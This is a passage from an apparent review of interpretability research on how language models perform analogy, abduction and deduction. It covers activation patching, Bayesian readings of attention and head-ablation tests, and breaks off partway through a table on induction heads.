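Lee and colleagues first blocked the last position from attending to particular words, in one fifth of the layers at a time. Blocking *Persuasion* made little difference. Blocking "Jane Austen" or *1984* in the middle and upper layers did considerable harm, with the effect for "Jane Austen" appearing in slightly earlier layers. Because "Jane Austen" comes after *Persuasion*, its position can already hold the relation between them. When the model got an analogy wrong, blocking "as" also changed its output, mainly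 in the early to middle layers. This suggested that something goes wrong where "as" links the two pairs.

They then examined what these positions contain by moving a vector into another text and seeing how the model continued that text. To test for the relation, they replaced the vector for the last word in "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of, ... *Persuasion* is to x" with the vector for "Jane Austen" from the analogy, and checked whether the model continued with "author of". To test for an entity's attributes, they moved the vector into a list of short descriptions and checked whether the continuation mentioned related people, places or works.

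Attributes were equally easy to recover whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but the relation was much harder to recover when the model had failed. A model that failed therefore still represented Austen as a novelist, but represented her connection to the book more weakly.

One weakness of this method is that the new text names *Persuasion*, so the model could infer "author of" from the title and the vector for Austen, even if the vector did not contain the relation. But if the model were only doing this, the relation should have been just as easy to recover in the analogies it got wrong, since the attributes were intact there. The difference in recovery between right and wrong cases is therefore better evidence that the vector contains the relation than the raw success rate is.

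### Why a known relation can fail to transfer

A model may fail at an analogy because it hasn't found the relation or because it doesn't apply the relation. Lee and colleagues separated these causes in two steps, using the relations "author of", "composer of" and "official language of". First, in analogies that a model had got wrong, they replaced the first pair with a pair from an analogy it had got right that used the same relation. If the original pair had been the problem, the new one should help. For analogies that the model still got wrong, they copied the vector for the second entity, such as "Jane Austen", to the position of "as".

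| Errors corrected | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 35.6% | 32.3% | 38.4% |
| By the patch, of those still wrong | 30.5% | 25.9% | 38.1% |
| By either step | 55.3% | 49.8% | 61.9% |

Changing the first pair fixed roughly a third of the errors. In most of the other cases, the model still failed, even though it had solved another analogy with the new pair. The patch corrected some of these failures, which suggests that the relation was available at "Jane Austen" but did not reach the rest of the text. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who find it hard to discover a relation but fairly easy to apply once they know it.

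Lee and colleagues reported the patch's effect for the best combination of layers, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. The combinations that worked also suggest a reason for the failures. The patch worked best when the vector came from the layers up to the middle and was inserted into an early layer at "as". An ordinary forward pass can't move information back to an earlier layer. If the relation takes shape at "Jane Austen" in layer 20, later positions can read it only from layer 21 onwards, which leaves few layers to apply it to *1984*. The patch may help partly by giving the model more layers to work with. Lee and colleagues say only that the information has to pass through a certain number of layers before the model can use it.

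### Matching two stories

Longer analogies also require finding which elements correspond. Lee and colleagues gave chat versions of the models a story and two candidates. One candidate had the same relational structure as the story but few of its words, and the other shared many of its nouns. The model had to pick the analogous story with the candidates in both orders. Of 360 questions, Llama-2-13B answered 150 correctly, Qwen2.5-14B 197 and Gemma-2-9B 219.

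Probes on Qwen's attention heads could tell analogous pairs from pairs that only shared words. In layers 20 to 30, they were right 82.9 per cent of the time on average. To see which elements the model might be matching, Lee and colleagues compared the vectors of all tokens in two stories. They counted two tokens as matched if each was the other's most similar token, and calculated

alignment = number of matched pairs / number of tokens in the shorter story

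If the stories have 12 and 10 tokens and 4 pairs match, the alignment is 0.4. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs".

When Qwen answered correctly, the story was better aligned with the analogous candidate than with the distractor, most clearly in the middle layers. When it answered wrongly, the distractor was better aligned in most layers. Surface resemblance misleads people in a similar way, as in the experiment that asked them to think of a film with the same structure as a given situation.

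These results are correlational because Lee and colleagues did not alter the alignment to see whether the answer changed. The results on the alignment of counterparts in Gemma 2 were also mostly correlational. In addition, the score compares tokens one at a time. In Gentner's account, "water" corresponds to "air" because each has the same relations to the other elements of its story, and the score does not check those relations.

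### The dispute over altered alphabets

Researchers argued about analogy from test results alone before they could examine these mechanisms. In one letter-string problem, a type Douglas Hofstadter popularized, "a b c" changes to "a b d", and the task is to change "i j k" in the same way. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or surpassed people on many such problems and on several other kinds of analogy. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text.

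Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell objected that the models might rely on familiar sequences. They rearranged the alphabet, or replaced its letters with symbols, and stated the new order in the problem. The relation "next in the order" was unchanged, so a reasoner who understood it should have had little trouble. People still did well on simple problems, but the GPT models' accuracy dropped sharply. The difference was smaller on harder problems because people did poorly too.

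Webb and colleagues replied that the altered problems also test counting. To find the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to keep track of positions in a list, and language models of the time were bad at this. When GPT-4 could write and run code to count, it solved the altered problems. Webb and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 had understood the analogy and had failed only at carrying it out.

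Later experiments give some support to both sides. Lee and colleagues found that models can represent a relation without being able to apply it, which is the kind of failure Webb and colleagues proposed. But Opiełka and colleagues found no stable representation of "next" and "previous", and they linked this to the models' trouble with such problems. Yang and colleagues used letter strings that follow the ordinary alphabet, so their result doesn't settle the question, but patching could. If the same heads carried "next in the order" for both the ordinary and a rearranged alphabet, the model would have a relation it can apply to an unfamiliar sequence, even when it then picks the wrong letter.

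## Evidence on abduction

Abduction covers both forming explanations and choosing the best one. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, calls these steps generation and selection, and notes that some studies test only one and others test both. Selection is easier to study because researchers can often calculate how probable each hypothesis should be once the hypotheses are fixed.

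### Probability and explanatory merit

The philosopher Gilbert Harman, who introduced the term "inference to the best explanation" in 1965, suggested judging explanations by their simplicity, their plausibility and how much they explain. He did not say how to weigh these against each other. Probability theory offers a precise rule, Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

P(h | e) ∝ P(h) × P(e | h)

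P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(e | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to 1 gives the posterior.

A hypothesis can have a high likelihood, meaning that it makes the evidence probable, without being a good explanation. A drop in the barometer makes a storm quite likely, for example, but doesn't cause it. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about this. Some philosophers hold that the best explanation is just the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Igor Douven argues that good explanations deserve a bonus in probability beyond what the prior and the likelihood give them.

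### How a softmax could choose

The softmax in an attention head can carry out Bayes' theorem exactly. Suppose the grass is wet in the morning, and the candidate explanations are rain, a sprinkler and neither of these. If the head's score for each hypothesis is

s = log P(h) + log P(e | h)

then exp(s) is the prior times the likelihood. The softmax divides each of these products by their sum, here 0.295, and returns the posterior:

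| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of wet grass | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.61 |
| Sprinkler | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.27 |
| Neither | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.12 |

A dot product can supply these scores. Each hypothesis can have its own position, with a key that lists its log prior, the log likelihood of wet grass and the log likelihood of dry grass. After an observation of wet grass, the query is (1, 1, 0), which adds the log prior to the log likelihood of wet grass. The query is multiplied by √3 to cancel the usual division by √d.

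Each new observation adds the logarithm of its probability under the hypothesis to the sum. Suppose we also see that the street is dry, which has a probability of 0.05 after rain, 0.9 after a sprinkler and 0.95 otherwise. The posteriors become 0.08, 0.63 and 0.29, so the sprinkler becomes the best explanation. Adding the logarithms is correct only if the two observations are independent given the hypothesis.

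The head then averages the values in these proportions, which is correct for prediction. If the neighbour's lawn is wet with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.1 otherwise, the head, given only the wet grass, outputs 0.59, the correct overall probability that the neighbour's lawn is wet. Selecting one explanation requires sharper weights. Doubling all the scores would raise the weight on rain from 0.61 to 0.81.

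None of this explains where the hypotheses come from, because the head can only weigh candidates that already have a position and a key. If a burst pipe soaked the lawn but is not among the candidates, the head cannot add it. Because the weights always add up to 1, they also don't show whether a good candidate is missing. The arithmetic is also not evidence about real models, since any set of positive weights that add up to 1 has the form of a posterior for some choice of priors and likelihoods. This includes the weights of a head that only looks up the previous word.

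### The claim that transformers are Bayesian networks

*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026), a single-author preprint, makes a much stronger claim. A Bayesian network is a set of statements with links that record how the probability of one depends on others. Belief propagation computes posteriors in such a network. In each round, it updates the probability of every statement using the current probabilities of its neighbours. If the links form a tree, with no loops, the result is exact after enough rounds.

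Coppola's construction gives each statement its own position, with eight numbers that include its current probability, the strength of its links and the index of a neighbour. Two attention heads find the neighbours by matching indices and fetch their probabilities, m₀ and m₁. The MLP then combines them:

m_new = m₀m₁ / (m₀m₁ + (1 − m₀)(1 − m₁))

One layer performs one round. The design resembles the hand-set Horn network, with probabilities in place of true and false. In Coppola's example, Jack likes Jill with probability 0.8, Jill likes Jack with probability 0.4, and the question is whether they date. The formula gives about 0.73 because it treats the two inputs as independent evidence for the same statement. If dating required both to like each other, and these two events were independent, the probability could be at most 0.32.

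The construction needs an MLP that uses the sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The MLP must also work with log-odds, log(m / (1 − m)) for a probability m, which the sigmoid turns back into probabilities. But in the preprint's general description, an MLP applies the sigmoid to weighted sums of its inputs, and no weighted sum of probabilities yields their log-odds. Coppola accepts that a network with the more common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, may compute the right outputs in a different way.

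The title refers to a further theorem, that every sigmoid transformer performs belief propagation, whatever its weights. Coppola calls the proof "definitional". For any given weights, he defines a network whose links are the attention weights and whose update rule is the MLP. Running the transformer is then the same computation as running belief propagation on that network. He answers the charge that this is trivial by saying that the content lies in identifying the two. But the theorem also covers transformers with random weights, which explain nothing. It also gives no reason to think that the "statements" in the implied network mean anything. Coppola checked his proofs with the program Lean, which confirms that the theorems follow from the definitions but cannot confirm that the definitions fit real models.

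His experiments are small. He trained a ReLU model with about 5,000 parameters on networks of two variables joined by one link, and its posteriors were off by 0.00075 on average. For networks with loops, he ran belief propagation without a transformer, and it settled on nearly correct values in all 500 trials. He did not test a pretrained language model. The preprint therefore supports the view that suitable weights exist and that training can find them in the simplest case. In both cases the input supplies the hypotheses and the links between them.

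### Small transformers trained to weigh hypotheses

Training a model to predict the next token favours correct posteriors, which are the probabilities of possible hidden causes given the preceding tokens. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) shows that the average penalty is lowest when the model averages the predictions that follow from each possible cause, weighted by that cause's posterior. This holds for any architecture, but it describes the ideal outcome of training, which a real model may not reach.

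One task tested how closely small transformers' predictions match the correct ones. Each text used a new secret code that paired 20 symbols with each other, and the model had to predict the partner of the next symbol. With more than 10¹⁸ possible codes, memorising them would not help. The model's uncertainty differed from the correct value by only 0.003 bits on average. This is an easy test of inference, though, because the correct prediction spreads the probability evenly over the symbols not yet used.

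Their second task, which uses hidden Markov models, is closer to abduction. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state. Working out the state from the symbols means reasoning from effects to a cause, like guessing the weather from whether passers-by carry umbrellas. Each text described a new process with five hidden states and then listed its symbols. The transformer's error was below 0.0001 bits on sequences of the training length and 0.03 bits on sequences two and a half times as long. A variant without attention in its top two layers did fairly well at the training length, but its error on the longer sequences was 1.79 bits.

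Probes suggested that the MLPs did most of the numerical updating and that attention mainly retrieved the information the MLPs needed. These models therefore seem closer to Coppola's construction, where the MLP computes the posterior, than to the wet-grass head, where the softmax does. Attention isn't essential for such updating. In a comparison of small models, Mamba, which has no attention, tracked the hidden states more accurately than the transformer.

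*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) used more general hypotheses. Each text listed pairs of symbols that followed either a shift, which moves every symbol by the same amount (3 becomes 5 and 7 becomes 9), or an arbitrary code. With 16 symbols, one pair determines the shift and therefore all the other pairs, whereas a code leaves 15 possibilities for the second pair and 14 for the third. Three pairs that fit a shift are therefore 15 × 14 = 210 times as probable under a shift as under a code, which raises the probability of a shift from 0.5 to 0.995. The simpler hypothesis becomes more probable without any bonus for simplicity, so the likelihoods already account for at least part of what Harman listed as a separate merit.

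Whether the model learned to choose correctly depended on what the symbols meant. The last column shows the average error in the probability that the model assigned to the simpler kind of rule:

| Simpler rule | Symbols | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | Ordinary numbers | 0.04 |
| Shift | Arbitrary labels, same meaning in every text | 0.002 |
| Shift | Arbitrary labels, new meaning in every text | 0.92 |
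| Symbols swap in pairs | Arbitrary labels, new meaning in every text | 0.003 |

In the third row, the text began with a key to the new meanings. A model could learn to translate the labels perfectly when that was its only task, but a model that had to translate and then add was right only 18.6 per cent of the time, against 6.25 per cent for guessing. Increasing the number of parameters from 2.8 million to 316 million hardly helped. Under the rule in the last row, if a becomes b, then b becomes a. A model can check this by finding an earlier occurrence of a symbol, which attention does well whatever the symbol is. So the ability to choose between hypotheses carried over to new symbols when matching was enough to test them, but not when testing them required arithmetic.

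In a separate comparison, neither kind of rule included the other, and the model again chose almost perfectly. But in all these tasks, it was trained on both kinds of rule throughout and never had to generate a third. Dalal and colleagues also tested large language models on the tasks. These tended to favour the right hypotheses, but their probabilities were roughly 55 times less accurate than those of the small, specially trained model. This figure is only a rough guide because it compares the small model's full predictions with a few of the large models' most probable tokens.

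### Whether models use the beliefs they represent

Correct predictions don't show that a model represents the probabilities of the hidden states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for these probabilities in small transformers trained on hidden Markov models. With three hidden states, a belief is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. For some processes, the beliefs that can occur form a fractal, and a linear probe recovered this fractal from the residual stream.

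Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) explained in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* how attention computes such beliefs. Exact updating processes symbols one at a time, while an attention head reads all earlier symbols at once. They found that the heads carry out a partial version of the update in parallel, and they used this account to predict the heads' attention patterns and the vectors they write.

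Shai and colleagues did not test whether the model uses these beliefs. *Pretty Linear Liars: Unregularized Probes Favor Intervention-Unfaithful Features* (2026) runs that test on their network. It finds that unregularized probes, which have no penalty on large weights, tend to pick directions that reveal the belief but don't change the output in the right way when researchers alter them.

Other experiments did find beliefs that the model uses. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies transformers that predict the behaviour of two interacting agents and represent a separate belief about each. The researchers replaced one belief with the belief that a different text would have produced, then compared the new predictions with those that Bayes' theorem gives for the altered belief. They concluded that the model had learned how predictions depend on beliefs rather than memorising particular cases.

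The results for pretrained language models are mixed. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) argues that these models form such beliefs while reading a sequence; its baseline is a predictor that uses only the last few symbols. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that interventions on the belief had more effect in models that predicted the sequences better. But in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, a probe decoded the belief accurately and the interventions failed completely, even when they replaced the entire residual stream.

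### A diagnosis inside a language model

Lindsey and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of a pretrained model forming an explanation, using the same tracing method that they used to find the unspoken "Texas" between Dallas and Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Asked to name the one other symptom to ask about, it chose visual disturbances.

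The prompt mentioned no diagnosis. In the trace, the findings together activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. These activated features for its other signs, such as visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts were also active, but more weakly.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead produced a question about decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder disorders. The model had therefore represented a candidate hypothesis, which determined its next question. This sequence, a hypothesis and then a question based on it, matches the first two phases of Peirce's method, abduction and then deduction.

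The trace covers only one patient, with a textbook case of the disease. As doctors usually do, the model recalled a known diagnosis, one that its training texts must often have linked to these symptoms, so the trace shows hypothesis generation only in this sense. It also doesn't show how the model ranks the candidates. The second diagnosis took over once the first was removed, which is consistent with the two competing, but this would happen whether their strengths reflect probability, explanatory merit or how often each appears in medical texts.

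Salimi and colleagues' survey of research up to February 2026 lists finding the circuits behind abduction as future work. No later study appears to have isolated such a circuit in a pretrained model, whereas Hong and colleagues have found families of attention heads for deduction.

### Tests of explanation

Abe and colleagues tested abduction by rearranging syllogisms. Each of their 216 problems gives a rule, such as "All things that were in the bag are white", and an observation, such as "These balls are white". The model chooses among a hypothesis ("These balls were in the bag"), its negation and "neither is a good explanation". In half the problems, the right answer is "neither".

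Without examples, GPT-4 picked the right hypothesis in 90 of the 108 problems that had one, but got all 108 problems without one wrong. Its overall accuracy was 42 per cent, compared with 72 per cent on matching deduction problems. With eight worked examples, its accuracy rose to 96 per cent on deduction but fell to 29 per cent on abduction. Llama-3-70B reached 75 per cent on abduction with examples. Most models did worse when the rule contradicted common sense.

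The failures on "neither" are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. In those problems, the rejected hypothesis or its negation follows deductively from the premises. For example, if everything white was in the bag and these balls are white, then they were in the bag. Abe and colleagues count this answer as wrong because being in the bag does not explain the colour under that rule. But the task asks for the most plausible hypothesis, and one that must be true is plausible. The models may have misunderstood the question, and the worked examples apparently corrected this for Llama but not for GPT-4. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and they could not write out any reasoning because each answer was limited to ten tokens.

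In *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor*, Sun and Saparov (2025) asked models to produce hypotheses instead of choosing them. Each problem describes an invented world with some facts or rules missing and lists observations for the model to explain. A good answer explains many observations with few assumptions. If three cats all purr, for example, "all cats purr" is better than a separate assumption about each cat. Models managed this in simple worlds, but in more complex ones they often gave explanations that were wrong or needlessly complicated. Dalal and colleagues' small transformers did prefer the simpler rule, but they had been trained on exactly that choice.

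### The argument that models only appear to abduce

Floridi and colleagues argue that no language model of the current type performs abduction. A model learns from training which words tend to follow which, and because human texts are full of explanations, it learns to produce new ones in the same style. For instance, given a text in which Alice finds Bob unconscious next to a spilt cup of coffee, a model may suggest that he slipped, or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and then favour the first. On their view, it is reproducing how an investigator would write. Similarly, they hold that a model predicts the word "fire" in a sentence about smoke without inferring that there is a fire, as a person who saw smoke would.

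They add that models don't check their hypotheses against reality, and that they give an explanation even when the right answer is "I don't know". They call this "over-abduction". GPT-4's failure to answer "neither" fits the description, although that task's ambiguity could also explain it.

Floridi and colleagues' argument is weak where it infers what a model computes from how the model learns. Very different mechanisms can predict the next word, and in Agarwal and colleagues' tasks the best way to do so was to compute a posterior over hidden causes. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore mechanisms such as attention. They attribute success on reasoning tests to patterns in the training data, but this is hard to maintain for small models that choose correctly between hypotheses about symbols whose meaning changes with every text. In the diagnosis case, a model that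 only imitated the style of a medical discussion would not need to represent an unstated disease, and suppressing that representation should not have changed the model's question so coherently.

Floridi and colleagues also demand verification, which goes beyond abduction, since Peirce left the testing of hypotheses to induction. A detective who names a suspect has made an abductive inference before anyone checks the alibi. Floridi and colleagues themselves say that models seem to perform at least "weak abduction", producing a plausible hypothesis without committing to it. Their remaining objections are that nobody has shown a language model choosing an explanation because of how well it explains the evidence, or shown how one would form a hypothesis unlike any in its training data.

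*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) describes a possible case of a model producing a new hypothesis. Farmer gave the model a figure from a theory of gravitational waves. It proposed that the mathematical structure at the centre of the theory was equivalent to one that astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the match. Farmer uses the episode to argue that scientific abduction doesn't require a body that interacts with the world, and one genuine case would be enough to show this. But this is a single episode without controls, and Farmer says it doesn't show how often or how reliably models can make such discoveries. He has proposed a benchmark for them but hasn't yet run it.

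## Removing attention heads to test for reasoning modules

Pretrained models have attention heads that find the right rule, look up a fact or carry a pattern shown by a few examples. These heads could belong to a reasoning module, a separable set of components that performs one kind of inference on any content and does little else. They could also be general-purpose parts that the model uses for almost everything. The most direct way to find out is to remove them and test what the model can still do.

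If a model had a module for deduction, three things should happen when researchers remove it:

- The model loses the ability to deduce, whatever the subject and format of the problem.
- It keeps its other abilities, including the other kinds of inference.
- It suffers much more than it would from losing the same number of random heads.

The comparison with random heads matters because removing any heads can do some harm. Suppose that removing 30 chosen heads lowers accuracy on deduction from 90 to 50 per cent and on general knowledge from 70 to 60 per cent. If removing 30 random heads also lowers accuracy on general knowledge by 10 points, the chosen heads are special only for deduction. If removing random heads does not lower accuracy, the chosen heads contribute to general knowledge too.

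Even when removing heads impairs only deduction, the cause may be slight damage to a general ability, because errors accumulate over long derivations. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 82 per cent of 20-step derivations without an error. At 90 per cent per step, it completes only 12 per cent. The evidence for a deduction module would be stronger if removing a second set of heads destroyed analogy, for example, but spared deduction. Psychologists call the two results together a double dissociation.

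### Heads for choosing premises and rules

*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) reports the fullest removal test for deduction, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4. Each problem has 8 to 18 facts and rules about single letters, and solved examples show the model how to write out a derivation. At every step, the model lists the statements established so far, picks one or more of them as premises, names a rule and adds its conclusion. This is forward chaining, whereas the four-family circuit that Hong and colleagues found works back from the question.

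Most tokens in such a derivation are easy to predict. The models gave the right token a probability below 0.8 mainly at three decisions: which premise to use, whether to add another premise, and which rule to apply.

To find the heads that contribute to each decision, Nguyen and colleagues made pairs of problems that differ in a fact or a rule, and therefore in the correct choice. They then used activation patching, copying each head's activation from the original problem into the altered one, and scored the head by how much this raised the probability of the original problem's token. Patching at the altered fact or rule identifies heads that process it, and patching at the last token before the decision identifies heads that help make the decision.

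The reading heads were mostly in earlier layers than the decision heads. Choosing a rule depended on very few heads. In Llama, a single head raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points, and the highest scores in the Qwen models were above 12 points.

For each of the three decisions, Nguyen and colleagues selected the five highest-scoring reading heads and the five highest-scoring decision heads (eight of each in Phi-4), which together make up about 3 per cent of a model's heads. They set the outputs of these heads to zero throughout the problem and the derivation.

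Before the removal, Qwen3-8B got about 65 per cent of the steps right and Llama about 50 per cent. Afterwards, all four models scored close to zero. Removing only the heads for one decision, about 1 per cent of the total, reduced performance more than removing 3 per cent of heads at random.

Removing the heads also affected two established tests of deduction. In ProntoQA, a model judges whether a statement is true or false, and ProofWriter adds "uncertain" as a third answer. Phi-4 scored 44.6 per cent on ProntoQA and 29.2 per cent on ProofWriter, where guessing would give 50 and 33 per cent. The other models behaved similarly. The models still wrote derivations in the right format, but the steps were wrong. Heads identified on letter puzzles therefore matter for other content too. However, Nguyen and colleagues used the same style of written derivation in all these tests, so the results don't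 show that the heads matter for deduction in every format.

Nguyen and colleagues found that removing the heads also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. Removing the heads for a single decision lowered scores about as much as removing three times as many random heads. Removing all three groups lowered scores substantially more than removing the same number of random heads. In their introduction, Nguyen and colleagues call the loss "only a slight decrease" and treat it as support for a circuit for deduction. In their results section, they conclude that the heads also help with broad knowledge tasks, which fits the evidence better.

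One explanation is that these heads perform lookups that many tasks need. A head that matches a rule's premises with known facts may also match an exam question with its possible answers. Even the parts of a deduction share some heads. In Llama, three of the heads each read facts, rules and the conditions of rules, and one head in layer 17 contributes to several decisions. The Qwen models share heads mainly between decisions.

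The random comparison also does not control for layer. Nguyen and colleagues drew the random heads from the whole model, while the chosen heads cluster in certain layers. If removing heads from those layers does more harm than average, whichever heads are removed, then part of the difference between the two sets comes from the layers rather than the heads' role in deduction.

### Three head roles in eleven rules of logic

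Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied deductions that a model has to complete before it writes anything. A typical problem states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for the value of C. The 20,000 problems cover 11 rules of logic, such as double negation (not-not-A is equivalent to A). About half of the problems require an intermediate result. Each problem has a counterpart with a small change that reverses the answer.

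Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. One layer at a time, they first replaced the attention and MLP outputs for one part of the problem with an average over the text. This did the most harm in early layers for the facts, in middle layers for the logical expression, and in late layers for the question. The order was the same when the expression came before the facts, so it does not simply follow the order of the words. But it is only weak evidence of a special mechanism for logic. The model predicts its answer at the end of the question, so any task that combines facts with a question requires information to move there.

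Activation patching showed that the models' late layers still depended on the words "True" and "False" in the facts, even after much of this information had moved elsewhere. The effect was stronger for harder rules, with an average correlation of 0.45. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model keeps using the premises directly when it cannot compress everything it needs into one path to the answer.

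The researchers sorted the important heads into three roles by their attention patterns. Splitting heads, mostly in early layers, attend to the commas that separate parts of the problem. Transmission heads, most common in middle layers, collect information within a part and move it to that part's last token. Fact-retrieval heads, most common from the middle layers onwards, attend from the expression or the question back to "True" and "False".

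In the removal test, Chen and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros. They measured the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the wrong one. If this difference is 0.90 and a removal changes it by −0.24, it drops to 0.66. The table shows the changes for Qwen3-14B when the facts came first:

| Number of top heads | Fact-retrieval | Transmission | Splitting | All three roles | Random heads |
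|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.09 | −0.39 | +0.02 |
| 16 | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | −0.53 | +0.03 |
| 32 | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.21 | −0.62 | +0.05 |
| 64 | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.39 | −0.81 | +0.04 |

Removing up to 64 random heads hardly changed Qwen3-14B's answers, while removing heads with an identified role did clear damage. Chen and colleagues report that fact-retrieval heads matter at least as much as transmission heads in Qwen3 at every size, but these figures support that only when 32 or 64 heads are removed.

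The other model families did not show such a clean separation. Removing just eight heads with a role could cut Mistral's accuracy from 99.4 per cent to below 50, but removing random heads also caused a severe drop. Llama's accuracy fell from 60.2 per cent to about 55 whether it lost eight heads or 64, so the test could not distinguish the roles. Chen and colleagues suggest that all four models use the same mechanism, but that it is cleaner in models that are better at the task.

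Even Qwen3's result is less clear than it appears in the table. Chen and colleagues first looked for heads whose removal harmed the answers, then assigned roles to them, and drew the random heads from the rest, which had already seemed less important. The final test used new problems, so the difference is not just due to chance in the first selection. But the difference does not show that a head's role makes it important, because the selection already favoured important heads.

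The group of heads with a role is also large. In Qwen3-8B, it includes 370 of 1,152 heads, almost a third, when the facts come first. The work is therefore spread across many heads rather than confined to a compact module. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether removing heads also damaged other abilities.

The analysis also covered only problems that a model had solved in both the original and the altered version. These made up about 75 per cent of the problems for Qwen3 with the facts first, but only 35 to 40 per cent for Llama and Mistral. A model that guessed would get both versions right a quarter of the time, so the problems analysed for Llama and Mistral may include many lucky guesses. The findings describe successful answers and do not explain why models fail. Llama's accuracy in the removal test was also only 60.2 per cent before any heads were removed, which is hard to reconcile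 with using problems it had already solved.

### Heads that respond to content or structure

A module that performs one kind of inference across subjects should contain attention heads that respond more to a problem's structure than to its subject. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, looked for such heads in everyday reasoning. In one problem, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the model must choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Other problems ask for a cause, which is close to choosing an explanation in abduction. In one of these, a glass on a table breaks after Ali bumps something, and the model must choose whether Ali bumped the lamp or the glass.

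People were right 71 per cent of the time, and content strongly affected their answers. When the coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79 per cent of participants said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1 per cent said this when the coffee was replaced with stew. Gemma-4-12b, the model whose errors most resembled people's, was right 61 per cent of the time.

Studdiford and Lupyan classified Gemma's heads by activation patching. If a painting is north of Ali, replacing "north" with "south" should change the answer, while replacing "painting" with "mountain" should not. They counted a head as sensitive to abstraction if patching in its activation from the first kind of change affected the output more, and as sensitive to content if the second kind did.

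Removing the most content-sensitive heads, by setting them to zero, quickly made the model's answers less like people's. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than removing random ones, but it should have had more if the model had a module for abstract reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and language models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, though they found that the models also represent abstract structure.

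The experiment provides weaker evidence about correct reasoning than about human-like answers. If a head helps the model solve the stew problem, which people get wrong, removing that head makes the model more human-like. The heads ranked in the same order for accuracy, with content-sensitive heads mattering most, but the statistical evidence for this was much weaker. Content-sensitive heads also tend to be in earlier layers, so removing them disturbs more of the later computation. Gemma scored only 11 points above guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that solve these problems reliably. DeepSeek-R1 reached 90 per cent, and its answers were less like people's.

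Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, classified heads differently and got a result that seems to point the other way. They recorded the size of each head's output at every step while a model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, then calculated two scores for every pair of heads. The preservation score measures information that both heads carry and still share at the next step. The composition score measures information that only the two heads together provide, at both steps. For example, if a light is on exactly when its two switches are in different positions, the position of one switch isn't enough to work out whether the light is on, but the positions of both are.

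Heads with high composition scores were concentrated in the middle layers. Removing them from Gemma3-12B-IT reduced its accuracy in mathematics the most, removing random heads reduced it moderately, and removing heads with high preservation scores reduced it the least. Zhang and colleagues found the same trend in four other models. They also gave models word sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which both follow the pattern ABBA. Probes trained on the middle layers with one set of words identified the patterns in the other set better than probes trained on the outer layers.

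The two results are compatible because the methods define abstraction differently. Studdiford and Lupyan tested which change in the text a head responds to, while Zhang and colleagues measured how the sizes of the heads' outputs vary together, which does not directly show what the heads represent. Solving a mathematics problem also requires reading, arithmetic and planning, so a drop in accuracy does not show that a particular kind of inference was impaired. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions do not identify the algorithm the heads carry out, and that scoring heads in pairs may miss interactions among larger groups.

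### Two sets of heads for one ability

Copying from earlier in the text is simpler than any of the four inferences, and researchers understand its mechanism well. This makes it a useful check on what removal can establish. Yongzhong Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested three models with about a billion active parameters on random text that contained a pair of tokens A B and later A again, to be continued with B. He removed either the induction heads or the heads that always attend to the previous token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

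| Model | Intact | Without induction heads | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 4.40 |
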